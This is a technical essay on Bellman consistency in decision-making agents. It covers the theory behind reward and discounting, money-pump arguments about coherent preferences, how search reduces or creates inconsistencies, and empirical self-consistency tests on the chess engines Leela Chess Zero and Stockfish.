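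A Bellman equation follows from dynamic consistency in one step. Before taking action a in state s, the agent ranks the plans it could follow afterwards, and it ranks them the same way once it has acted. Two utility functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero point and their scale. Its utility before the action must therefore be a constant plus a positive multiple of its expected utility afterwards:

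U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[ U(s′) ]

The constant R acts as the reward and the multiple Γ as the discount factor. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action, and it may exceed 1 at some steps, provided there is discounting in the long run.

Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and the agent can jump down but can't climb up. These preferences satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed discount factor fits them. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that satisfy the Bellman equation for the optimal policy make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

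The optimal values can still fit a fixed discount factor. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards under which the agent's optimal utilities satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation, using the same subtraction that made a random Q table consistent. The evaluator then has zero residuals and gives the optimal actions the highest values, but it can rank inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters if the agent never finds the optimal policy.

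Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories of observations and actions. They prove that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms plus a fifth hold if and only if some reward function and discount factor represent the preferences. The reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and the discount factor lies between 0 and 1 but can vary from step to step. Under the fifth axiom, if one history is better than another, putting the same experience in front of both multiplies their difference in value by the discount factor for that experience.

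Some sensible goals violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a constraint can violate Independence. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected profit it can get while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, while plan B has a profit of 3 and a safety score of −1, so the company prefers A. Now mix each plan equally with a third plan that has a profit of 2 and a safety score of +1. Both mixtures meet the safety constraint, but the one with B has an expected profit of 2.5 and the one with A only 1.5, so the company now prefers the mixture with B.

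Their other example is an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. It receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will choose whichever it didn't get the first time, so its choice depends on a reward that the current state may not record. This goal breaks the fifth axiom, but adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem.

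Completeness has no such remedy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward functions can encode only goals that leave no two options incomparable. The dispute over money pumps is mainly about whether advanced agents must have complete preferences.

### Foreseeing or refusing the trades

An agent that knows the dealer's plan can escape the original pump by working backwards. If it held the pizza, it would pay a cent for the cookie, so accepting the pizza means ending up with the cookie and three cents less than it started with. It would rather keep the carrot, so it buys the carrot, refuses the pizza and stops, having paid one cent for something it prefers to a cookie.

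Foresight also protects the agent that overrates S. If it foresees that it will move to R and rate the claim at 0.5, it won't pay 0.7 for the claim. In effect, it uses the lookahead value as its price. The evaluator still rates S at 0.7, so its residual is unchanged, but the agent no longer trades on that rating.

Gustafsson replies with a pump that works because of foresight. The dealer first offers to leave for a cent, which would let the agent keep its cookie. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers pizza for the cookie, and if it refuses again, the carrot. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. The agent knows that it would accept the carrot at the end, so the second offer is a choice between pizza and the carrot, and it would take the pizza. The first offer is then a choice between pizza and the cookie minus a cent, so it pays the cent. It could have kept the cookie for free by refusing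 all three offers.

The agent could still escape by planning to refuse every offer and keeping to the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, known as resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that by the last offer the agent prefers the carrot, so keeping to the plan means acting against its preferences. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were a problem. If it binds itself in advance, it uses an option that wasn't in the original problem, and that option could be made too expensive to be worth taking.

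These replies are fairly convincing for circular preferences but weaker for incomplete ones, because an agent with incomplete preferences can keep to a plan without ever acting against a preference. Suppose an agent has the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might make both and lose a dollar. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg won't accept the egg minus a dollar. He shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its strict preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the trades.

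Gustafsson has a pump for incomplete preferences too, in which an agent that starts with the egg gets four offers, and accepting one ends the dealing:

1. Keep the egg and pay a dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar.

If the agent reached the last offer, it might accept, so it would take the album at the third offer instead of risking the extra dollar. At the second offer, it has no preference between the album and the egg minus two dollars, so it might pay the two dollars. It pays one dollar at the start to avoid that risk.

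Thornley's policy blocks this pump. An agent that has refused to pay one dollar won't pay two, and an agent that has refused the album won't take it and pay a dollar as well. Gustafsson would answer that rejected options are sunk costs, and that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. He finds it hard to see why departing from the plan would be irrational when the agent doesn't prefer the planned option.

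That seems right, but Thornley only needs to show that an agent could follow the policy, not that departing from it would be irrational. In a Markov decision process, the policy requires the state to include the options already turned down. An agent with a memory can keep track of those options, so that its choices depend only on its current state.

Thornley claims more broadly that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing strategies that are worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about such strategies. Dutch book arguments, which derive a sure loss from incoherent bets, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also rely on completeness.

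In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic replied that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that he was using earlier authors' definition of a coherence theorem, and that none of the cited results meets it. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the underlying claim more precise, argues that it is false in general, and looks for versions that might be true.

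Even where a money pump would work, the risk of losing money may not make the agent more coherent. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) says the risk will do so only if the agent can detect the problem, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it, and it can change its own preferences. An evaluator that learns from temporal-difference errors doesn't need to meet these conditions. Training adjusts its value of 0.7 at S towards the 0.5 at R whenever the agent moves from S to R, even if no one is trading with it.

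## What search corrects and what it leaves uncorrected

An agent can also use lookahead values without retraining its evaluator, by searching before each decision. This gives two evaluators to test. The raw evaluator, V, rates a state directly. The searched evaluator computes a state's value by looking h steps ahead, which gives TʰV if the search is exhaustive. Search can therefore keep many of V's contradictions from affecting the agent's decisions without changing V.

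### Exact backup

An exhaustive search of depth h builds a tree of every state the agent can reach within h steps, with the current state at the root. It applies V only to the leaves, the states at the bottom of the tree, and uses the known payoff instead for any leaf that is an ending. For each state just above the leaves, it then computes the lookahead value of every action and keeps the highest. It repeats this level by level up to the root. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) writes the procedure as repeated applications of the Bellman operator to the leaf evaluator.

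Search gives every state above the leaves exactly its lookahead value, so the residuals of these states within the tree are zero, even if the leaf ratings are random numbers. Search never uses V's ratings of these states, so the errors in those ratings disappear, but V's errors at the leaves remain.

In the problem with states S, L and R, searches from S give these values:

| State | V | Depth-one search from S | Depth-two search from S |
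|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| L | 0.4 | 0.4 (leaf) | 0.6 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 (leaf) | 0.5 |

At depth one, S has a value of 0.5, which agrees with the values of L and R because it is the higher of 0.4 and 0.5. But L keeps its bad rating of 0.4, although an ending worth 0.6 is one move away. At depth two, the leaves are all endings, so the search doesn't use V and every value is correct.

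### How much the residuals shrink

The searched evaluator runs a new full-depth search from each state, so its values can be inconsistent across states even when the values within each tree agree. At depth one, it rates S at 0.5, but it rates L at 0.6 when it searches from L. Its residual at S is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is smaller in absolute value than V's largest residual of 0.2.

A general bound follows from the contraction property. The residual of TʰV is TʰV − T(TʰV). Applying T once more at the end is the same as applying it once more at the start, so the residual is also

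TʰV − Tʰ(TV)

This is the difference between two searches of depth h, one with V at the leaves and one with TV. If V's largest absolute residual is ε, then V and TV differ by at most ε at any state. Each application of T multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, so after h applications

largest residual of TʰV ≤ γʰ × largest residual of V

With γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.90 at depth 10 and 0.37 at depth 100. Halving the bound takes 69 steps. With γ = 0.9, the factor is about 0.35 at depth 10.

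The bound on the loss from greedy play improves at the same rate. An agent that searches h steps ahead acts greedily on V after h − 1 backups, whose largest residual is at most γʰ⁻¹ε. Its loss is therefore at most 2γʰε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, searching ten steps ahead instead of one lowers the bound only from 198ε to 181ε.

Under a fixed policy, the searched evaluator's residual at a state is γʰ times the average of V's residuals at the states the policy reaches h steps later. Search therefore shrinks the residual by more than the bound implies when V is more consistent at those later states than at the original one, and can increase it when V is less consistent there.

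Without discounting, γʰ is 1 at every depth, so search can't increase the largest residual but may not shrink it. Suppose a corridor of 50 states leads to an ending worth 0, and V assigns 1 to every state in the corridor. The only nonzero residual is at the last state. A ten-step search correctly gives the last ten states a value of 0 but still gives the others 1, which moves the residual of 1 back ten steps. It disappears only when the search is 50 steps deep, enough to reach the ending from every state.

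The same applies to two-player games, because taking the minimum at the opponent's turns can't widen a gap between two sets of ratings either. Chess has no discounting, and search reaches only some of its endings. Those endings supply exact values, but the value of every other line still depends on V at its leaf. We therefore have to measure how much a deeper search will help a chess engine, because we can't predict this from the bound.

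Search may never reduce the residuals in a problem that has no endings. Suppose two states lead only to each other, with no reward or discounting, and V rates them at 1 and 0. Each backup swaps the ratings, so the residuals start at +1 and −1 and switch signs with each additional level of depth. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, reduce residuals faster by mixing the result of each round of backups with the original ratings. Here, their first round gives the original ratings a weight of one half, so both states get 0.5 and the residuals become zero.

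For a fixed policy with γ = 0.99, the largest residual after 100 rounds of Lee and Ryu's method is at most about 0.022 times V's largest value error. Their bound for ordinary backups is 0.73 times that error. Ordinary search is therefore far from the fastest way to make ratings agree, at least in the worst case. But their method has to update all states' ratings together, whereas an agent can search from just its current state.

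### Monte Carlo tree search

Exhaustive search quickly becomes too expensive. With 30 moves in each position, a search six moves deep has 729 million leaves. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows a small, uneven tree, concentrating on the moves that look best. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe its most widely used version, UCT, as a loop with three steps:

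1. Selection: starting from the root, choose the move with the highest score, move to the next position and repeat until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree. A move's score is its average result so far plus a bonus, c√(log N / n), where N counts visits to the current position and n counts visits to the position after the move. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
2. Evaluation: rate the new position and add it to the tree. The rating may come from a learned evaluator or from playing random moves to the end of the game.
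3. Backpropagation: add the result to the running average of every position on the path back to the root.

The third step differs from exact backup. If a position has an average of Q after n visits and the next result is R, its new average is (nQ + R)/(n + 1). There is no maximum in this formula. Suppose a root has two moves, one with 100 visits and an average of 0.6, the other with 20 visits and an average of 0.3. The root's value is

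(100 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3) / 120 = 0.55

which is below the 0.6 of its best move. The best-action residual at the root is −0.05, even though the search itself calculated all three numbers.

The 0.55 is correct for a player who chooses the first move five times out of six, so the residual is negative for the same reason as the coin-flipper's. The average includes the visits the search made to the worse move while testing it. It also includes V's own rating of each position below the root, which counts as that position's first visit. Later visits in Monte Carlo tree search only dilute this rating, whereas exact backup discards it.

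As the search continues, the better move gets a growing share of the visits and the root's average approaches the best move's value. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best action in the limit, but Coquelin and Munos later showed that this can take time that grows faster than exponentially with the tree's depth. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Shah, Xie and Xu analyse what a finite number of simulations achieves, treating the search as a way to improve a supplied value function.

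Replacing the average with the maximum would remove the −0.05. However, according to *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), taking the maximum overestimates a position's value while averaging underestimates it, so programs usually average when they have few simulations and prefer the maximum when they have many. The paper proposes a compromise called the power mean, which raises each move's value to a power p, averages the results weighted by visits, and takes the pth root. In the example, this gives 0.55 for p = 1, 0.56 for p = 2 and 0.59 for p = 10.

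### What AlphaZero's search optimises

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a different bonus in the selection step. A policy network supplies a prior, meaning a probability for each move before any search, and the bonus is proportional to that probability. DeepMind's engineers designed the formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The shares of visits that the moves receive come close to the probabilities y that maximise

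Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ × KL(prior, y)

The first term is the average value of picking moves with probabilities y, according to the search's estimates Q. The second term penalizes departures from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how different the two distributions are. The weight λ equals c√N / (A + N) for N simulations and A moves, so it falls roughly as 1/√N.

Suppose the two moves worth 0.6 and 0.3 have equal prior probabilities and c = 1. If the estimates stay fixed, the solution gives the better move a probability of 86% after 100 simulations and 98% after 10,000, which raises the average value from 0.56 to 0.595. Part of the gap between the root's value and that of its best move is therefore by design. The search balances its estimates against the policy network and gives the estimates more weight as the number of simulations grows.

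With few simulations, the visit shares are a poor approximation. Five visits can't represent a probability of 3%, and a promising new leaf may need many more visits before it changes the shares. Grill and colleagues tested this on MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game, by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has up to 18 actions, the exact solution gave much higher scores with 5 simulations per move but only slightly higher scores with 50. They also note that the search slightly underestimates the value of the policy it is following, because positions below the root have had fewer simulations than the root.

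### Why the maximum favours overrated moves

Even exact backup is biased when V is noisy. Suppose a player has two moves, both truly worth 0, and V independently rates each at +1 or −1 with equal probability. V's errors average to zero for each move. But the search takes the higher rating, which is +1 three times out of four and −1 only when both errors are negative, so the backed-up value averages 0.5 instead of 0.

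If V also rates the current position at 0, which is correct, its residual there averages −0.5. An evaluator that is right on average can therefore differ from its own lookahead in a predictable direction. In this example, the search makes the current position's rating less accurate. This doesn't violate the earlier bound on value error, because V was already wrong by 1 at the leaves.

*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) describes overestimation bias as the result of estimating the expected maximum instead of the maximum expected value, and traces the problem to Clark's 1961 work in statistics. The bias grows with the number of moves. If every move is worth 0 and V misjudges each one independently by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the highest of ten estimates averages 0.998, because at least one move is almost certain to be overrated. The bias also depends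 on the errors differing between moves. If V misjudged every move by the same amount, the maximum would be +1 or −1 equally often and would average 0.

In a two-player game, the opponent's choices bias the root's value in the other direction. Suppose each of the player's two moves allows two replies, with the same kind of errors at the four leaves. The opponent picks the lower rating after each move, and the player picks the higher of the two results. The root's value averages −0.125, compared with 0.875 if the player had chosen at both levels.

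Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing an action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. In the first example, an independent second estimate of the chosen move would average 0, the correct value. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN, the usual version for deep networks, only partly removes the bias.

In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found that the bias can cause search to make a good agent play worse. They added exhaustive search to fully trained Rainbow agents, which use deep Q-learning to play Atari games at superhuman level. A simulator gave the search exact future states and rewards. The search still often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play. Searching one step ahead caused the largest drop.

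In one *Breakout* position, the ball is falling and the agent should move left, which its Q values for that position favour. After it moves left, the Q values are accurate and low, since the agent is about to lose anyway. The agent rarely moved right during training, so the Q values after that move are inaccurate and happen to be higher. The one-step search therefore moves right.

If the Q values had been consistent, the action chosen by Q would have matched the one chosen by one step of lookahead, except in ties. The two methods gave the same action in only 18% of states in *Breakout* and 1.96% in *Frostbite*. The average residual was smaller for the agent's usual actions than for the others, by a factor of 1.5 in *Breakout* and 2 in *Frostbite*.

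Hallak and colleagues model this by assuming that the leaf ratings are right on average but noisier if the first move isn't the agent's usual one. If the standard deviation of the noise is σₒ after the usual move and σₑ after any other, a search of depth d over A actions inflates the best alternative more than the usual move by approximately γᵈ times

√(2 log A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

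With σₒ = 1, σₑ = 2 and d = 2, this expression is about 2.5 for 4 actions and 3.9 for 18. *Frostbite*, which has 18 actions, suffered the most. The expression grows slowly with depth, while γᵈ shrinks exponentially, so the bias eventually falls as the search gets deeper and relies more on exact rewards.

Their remedy subtracts the estimated extra inflation from every unusual first move. They estimate the noise from the residuals at the root. An action's Q value and its lookahead value both estimate the same quantity, so half their squared difference estimates the variance. With this correction, scores rose steadily with depth. At depth four they were often more than twice those of the original agent, and about five times as high in *BeamRider*. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several values for a constant that scales the correction. Still, the residuals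 here helped identify locally which ratings not to trust.

### When deeper search makes worse decisions

Around 1980, Beal and Nau independently found artificial games in which deeper search makes decisions worse, contrary to what game programmers usually expect. This effect is now called lookahead pathology. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) attributes the basic difficulty to the statistical mistake of applying minimax to estimated values instead of estimating the minimax value.

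Suppose a player has ten moves, all losing, and V wrongly rates each as winning 10% of the time, independently. The search then finds an apparent win 65% of the time. Now suppose the opponent has ten moves one level higher. If all ten lead to positions like this, the search misses the opponent's win only if it misjudges all ten positions, which happens about 1% of the time. If only one does, and V rates the results of the other nine correctly, the search misses the win 65% of the time.

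Abramson studied board splitting, a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two players start with a square board filled with random 1s and 0s. They take turns cutting it into equal strips and keeping one, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally. The horizontal player wins if the last square is a 1. Counting the 1s on a board is a fairly accurate way to evaluate it. In large enough games, however, a program that uses this count can become less likely to choose the right move as it searches deeper.

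Nau and Pearl proposed different explanations for why chess and checkers don't show this pathology. Nau argued that neighbouring positions in chess have related values, while those in board splitting are nearly independent. Pearl argued that real games have many early endings, where a deeper search finds exact values instead of estimates. He calculated that without such endings, an evaluator's accuracy would have to improve by more than 50% with each level to avoid pathology.

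To test Pearl's explanation, Abramson gave the program a second evaluator, which recognised some forced wins in the middle of the game, such as a complete row of 1s. He played 100 random games for each of several board sizes. The second evaluator wasn't pathological in any of the cases where the first was, and it did better in the other cases too. In one case, the horizontal player won 90 games out of 100 with it, compared with 66 when both players just counted 1s. This somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the second evaluator also favoured the horizontal player.

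Pathology also occurs in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology was most pronounced when each position had many possible moves, nearby positions had little similarity and the evaluator could output only a few distinct values.

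Pathology occurs in the 8-puzzle, which has a single player, so it doesn't require an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in pathfinding. The paper reports an earlier finding by Luštrek that pathology doesn't occur if the estimated distance to the goal is admissible and consistent. An admissible estimate is never too high. A consistent estimate never exceeds the distance to the next state plus the estimate at that state, which is a one-sided version of Bellman consistency. This conflicts with Sadikov and Bratko's finding that overestimates prevented pathology in the 8-puzzle.

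Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can be pathological even if V is perfect. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one of the players. In a winning position, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. When the critical rate is 1, only one move keeps the win.

Suppose the critical rate is 1 and each position has two moves. At the root, one move wins and the other loses. Two moves after the root move, the player is winning in two of the four positions that follow the winning move and in one of the four that follow the losing move. Three moves after it, the counts are six and five out of eight. The winning move leads to exactly one more winning position than the losing move at every level, while the number of positions doubles from each level to the next.

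If the search explores all moves evenly, its averages for the right and wrong moves become almost the same. Over a complete tree that extends ten moves beyond the first, the right move has only about 0.5 percentage points more winning positions than the wrong one, and an incomplete last level can outweigh that difference. Averaging causes this failure, since exact minimax would find the right move immediately from the same perfect ratings.

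The proof assumes an exploration constant c of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, but pathology appeared at much lower values in experiments. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, drew evaluations from those of the chess engine Stockfish, and searched between 10 and 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant and number of moves they tried. At 0.9, whether it did so depended on the other settings, and the effect was clearest with many moves and more even exploration. At 0.5, it almost never happened. Exact minimax was also pathological with these imperfect evaluations, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

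They estimated from Stockfish searches that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. This doesn't show that more search makes chess programs worse, because the critical rate changes during a game and nearby positions have related evaluations. They left tests in real games for future work and recommended plotting decision quality against search effort before using the method.

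### A fresh search from the next position

A searching agent usually plays one move and then searches again. Efroni and colleagues point out that a search of depth h produces Tʰ⁻¹V at the positions just after the root, as well as TʰV at the root. When the agent reaches one of those positions, a new search of depth h produces TʰV there. The new leaves are one step further ahead, so the two searches can give different values for the same position. The difference is the residual of Tʰ⁻¹V, which is at most γʰ⁻¹ε.

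For example, suppose an agent at A can take a certain payoff of 0.6 or move to B. From B it can go to C or D, each of which leads to a single ending. V assigns 0.8 to C and 0.5 to D, but the ending beyond C is worth only 0.3, while the one beyond D is worth 0.5. There is no discounting. Searching two steps ahead from A, the agent gets a value of 0.8 for B and goes there, planning to continue to C. Searching two steps ahead from B, it reaches both endings and lowers the value of B to 0.5. It goes to D instead and ends up with 0.5, less than the 0.6 it turned down at A.

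If the agent searched only one step from B, it would reuse the same leaves and avoid contradicting itself, but it would then go to C and get 0.3. The new search contradicts the old one because it uses more information, and the agent is better off following it. A depth-three search from A would have prevented the mistake, but a similar error one step further away could still mislead the agent.

With Monte Carlo tree search, the value can also change when a second search finds nothing new. In the example with 120 visits, the root has a value of 0.55. If the agent plays the better move, which the first search valued at 0.6, and a second search returns the same value, the agent's value for its position rises by 0.05. This increase is predictable because the first search already produced both numbers.

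## Chess engines tested on consecutive positions

Chess suits this test because its rules leave little to estimate. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on chess networks that play without search, models the game as a Markov decision process in which each move has only one possible outcome, rewards come only at the end, and γ = 1. The Bellman equation then involves only the ratings of positions. Fluri and colleagues used this equation in June 2023 to measure how often two superhuman engines give inconsistent ratings.

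### The forced-move and recommended-move checks

Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) for the player about to move. When only one move is legal, the ratings before and after it should be exact negatives of each other, because the move passes the turn to the opponent. If the first player's rating is −0.3, the opponent's should be +0.3. The sum of the two ratings is the Bellman residual.

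The recommended-move check applies the same comparison to positions where the player has a choice, using the move Leela ranks highest. It doesn't give the exact residual, because the lookahead value is the highest over all legal moves and the check covers only one. Suppose Leela rates a position at 0.4 for the player to move, but at 0.1 for the same player after the recommended move. If a new search after another move gives that player 0.35, the residual is at most 0.05, not 0.3. An exact test would need a separate search after every legal move.

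Fluri and colleagues also allow for some drift in an engine's ratings, since uncertain ratings should move towards a win, a draw or a loss as the game nears its end. They expect changes of roughly 1/N per half-move (one player's turn) when N half-moves remain, and don't count changes this small as failures. For example, a player rated at 0.5 who wins 50 half-moves later must gain 0.01 per half-move on average. The true values don't drift, because under perfect play every position is already a win, a draw or a loss. The drift therefore violates the Bellman equation, but an engine can avoid it only if its ratings are already right.

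### How often Leela contradicts itself

In the main experiment, Leela searched 400 nodes per position, which Fluri and colleagues chose because it was fast but still gave superhuman play. Each of the two checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games, taken after move 15 with at least ten pieces on the board. The researchers turned off parallel processing so that repeating a search gave practically the same rating, so randomness can't explain the differences.

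Most pairs of ratings nearly agreed. They differed by more than 0.1, which is 5 percentage points of expected score, in 2.6% of recommended-move tests and 0.4% of forced-move tests. They differed by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of recommended-move tests (about 120 positions) and 0.01% of forced-move tests (about 40 positions).

One of the worst cases came from a master-level game. Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black a 0% chance, because the move allows White to checkmate. The first estimate was wrong, and a player who trusted it would probably have lost.

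The test usually can't show which rating is wrong. Exact tables of results exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, but all the test positions had more. The published results also give only absolute differences, so they don't show whether Leela tends to overrate positions before a move or after it.

### How much more search helps

The test measures Leela's network and search together, so some of the differences may come from the search. The search's averages include the opponent's weaker replies, so a rating can change after a move even if the second search finds nothing new. The second search can also look further ahead than the first. This probably matters more for recommended moves, where the first search spent some of its nodes on other moves. After a forced move, the two searches cover almost the same positions, which may be why the forced-move check found fewer failures.

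To see how the failures depend on search, Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of nodes:

| Search nodes | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
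| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

With a single node there is no search, so the first row comes closest to testing the raw evaluator. A third of the differences in that row exceed 0.1. Searching 400 nodes makes differences above 0.1 about 13 times less common and differences above 0.5 about 100 times less common. Some of this improvement may come from better moves instead of better ratings, because the recommended move can change as the search grows.

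An eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. If failures are proportional to the number of nodes raised to the power −k, then k is the logarithm of that factor divided by the logarithm of 8, or about 0.5 for differences above 0.05, 0.8 for those above 0.1 and 0.9 for those above 0.25. Doubling the number of nodes therefore leaves between 53% and 69% of the failures. The 0.9 is imprecise because it was calculated from rounded percentages, which allow any value from 0.7 to 1.1.

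Fluri and colleagues describe the relationship as almost a straight line on logarithmic scales at every threshold, which is roughly true from 100 nodes upwards. But at the lowest threshold, the first hundredfold increase in search reduced failures only from 53.9% to 31.5%, a k of about 0.12. If k stays at 0.8 for differences above 0.1, reducing their share from 0.5% to 0.05% would take about 18 times as much search, or 57,000 nodes.

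### Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues ran the same checks on Stockfish 15.1, which searches with a form of minimax that skips lines it judges irrelevant. This version could rate positions with either a neural network (NNUE) or a "classical" formula written by human experts. The researchers set the number of nodes for each to match the playing strength of Leela with 400 nodes, which took about 81,000 nodes for NNUE and about 4.1 million for the classical formula. They also tested the classical formula with 81,000 nodes, which made it much weaker.

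| Stockfish evaluator and nodes | Recommended move, above 0.1 | Recommended move, above 0.5 | Forced move, above 0.1 | Forced move, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNUE, 81,000 | 15.8% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Classical, 4.1 million | 8.5% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Classical, 81,000 | 13.5% | 1.2% | 15.4% | 1.9% |

These percentages are much higher than Leela's, but they don't show that Stockfish is less consistent. Stockfish rates positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The researchers converted these ratings to Leela's scale using Stockfish's own estimates of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Stockfish outputs a 100% chance of winning once a win is likely enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. The conversion therefore pushes many of Stockfish's ratings towards −1 and +1 and exaggerates the differences between them.

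Comparing Stockfish with itself avoids most of this problem. Giving the classical version 50 times as many nodes reduced the share of recommended-move differences above 0.1 only from 13.5% to 8.5%, which gives a k of about 0.12. The share of large differences fell proportionally more, from 1.2% to 0.2%.

Fluri and colleagues take the comparison at 81,000 nodes as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluator. The recommended-move results fit this interpretation, since NNUE failed about as often as the classical formula despite playing far better. The forced-move results don't fit it, because switching to NNUE cut the share of differences above 0.1 from 15.4% to 7.3%, slightly more than the extra 4 million nodes did.

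### Rotated and mirrored boards

Two other checks in the same study test symmetry. One swaps the two sides' pieces, after which each player should get the rating the other had. Leela's rating differed from the expected value by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of these tests. The other check rotates or reflects boards without pawns or castling rights, where orientation doesn't affect the game. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of these tests, although this check used 200,000 artificial positions and counted the largest difference over seven transformations.

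A symmetry failure implies that there is a nonzero Bellman residual somewhere, because if every residual were zero from both positions to the end of the game, both ratings would be correct and therefore equal. The failure is not itself a residual, since neither position follows from the other and no Bellman equation links their ratings directly, and it doesn't show where the residual is. An evaluator that just counts pieces passes every symmetry test but still has residuals, because its rating changes whenever a forced move captures something.

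Random sampling can also miss the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined positions, to find ones where rotating the board changed Leela's rating as much as possible. With 1,600 nodes, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones. They didn't run a similar search for forced or recommended moves, so their percentages for those checks are weak evidence of what a determined opponent could find.

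### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published the forced-move test for a newer version of Leela. The closest repetition for Stockfish is *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025), which revisits a 2023 study by Méndez and colleagues. That study found many inconsistencies in Stockfish 15 when it searched only ten half-moves deep. Its tests covered symmetries and whether the rating stays roughly the same after the engine's best move.

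Doubling the search depth to 20 raised the failure rate of the best-move check on the original positions, many of which were randomly generated, by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the thresholds tested, but lowered it by 7.2 points on positions from real games. Stockfish 16 gave similar results. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every inconsistency disappeared beyond some depth, which varied by position.

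Martin and colleagues traced many of the symmetry failures to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Transforming the board changes this order, which changes the lines that the search skips. Making the orders match removed 95% of the rating differences between random positions and their mirror images at depth 10, but only 10% at depth 20. They call the effect a feature, not a bug, because enforcing a matching order would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is sensible for Stockfish's developers, but an engine that has to move at depth 10 still relies on its ratings at that depth, even when they contradict each other.

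The full Stockfish experiment can no longer be repeated on a current version because, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), Stockfish has had no handcrafted evaluation since version 16.1. Hu and colleagues instead tested six language models as chess evaluators, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model rated the two positions within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of 500 pairs of rotated positions. They also included pairs of positions one move apart, but they chose the moves at random and kept only those that changed Stockfish's rating substantially. This isn't a test of Bellman consistency, because a good evaluator should rate these positions differently.

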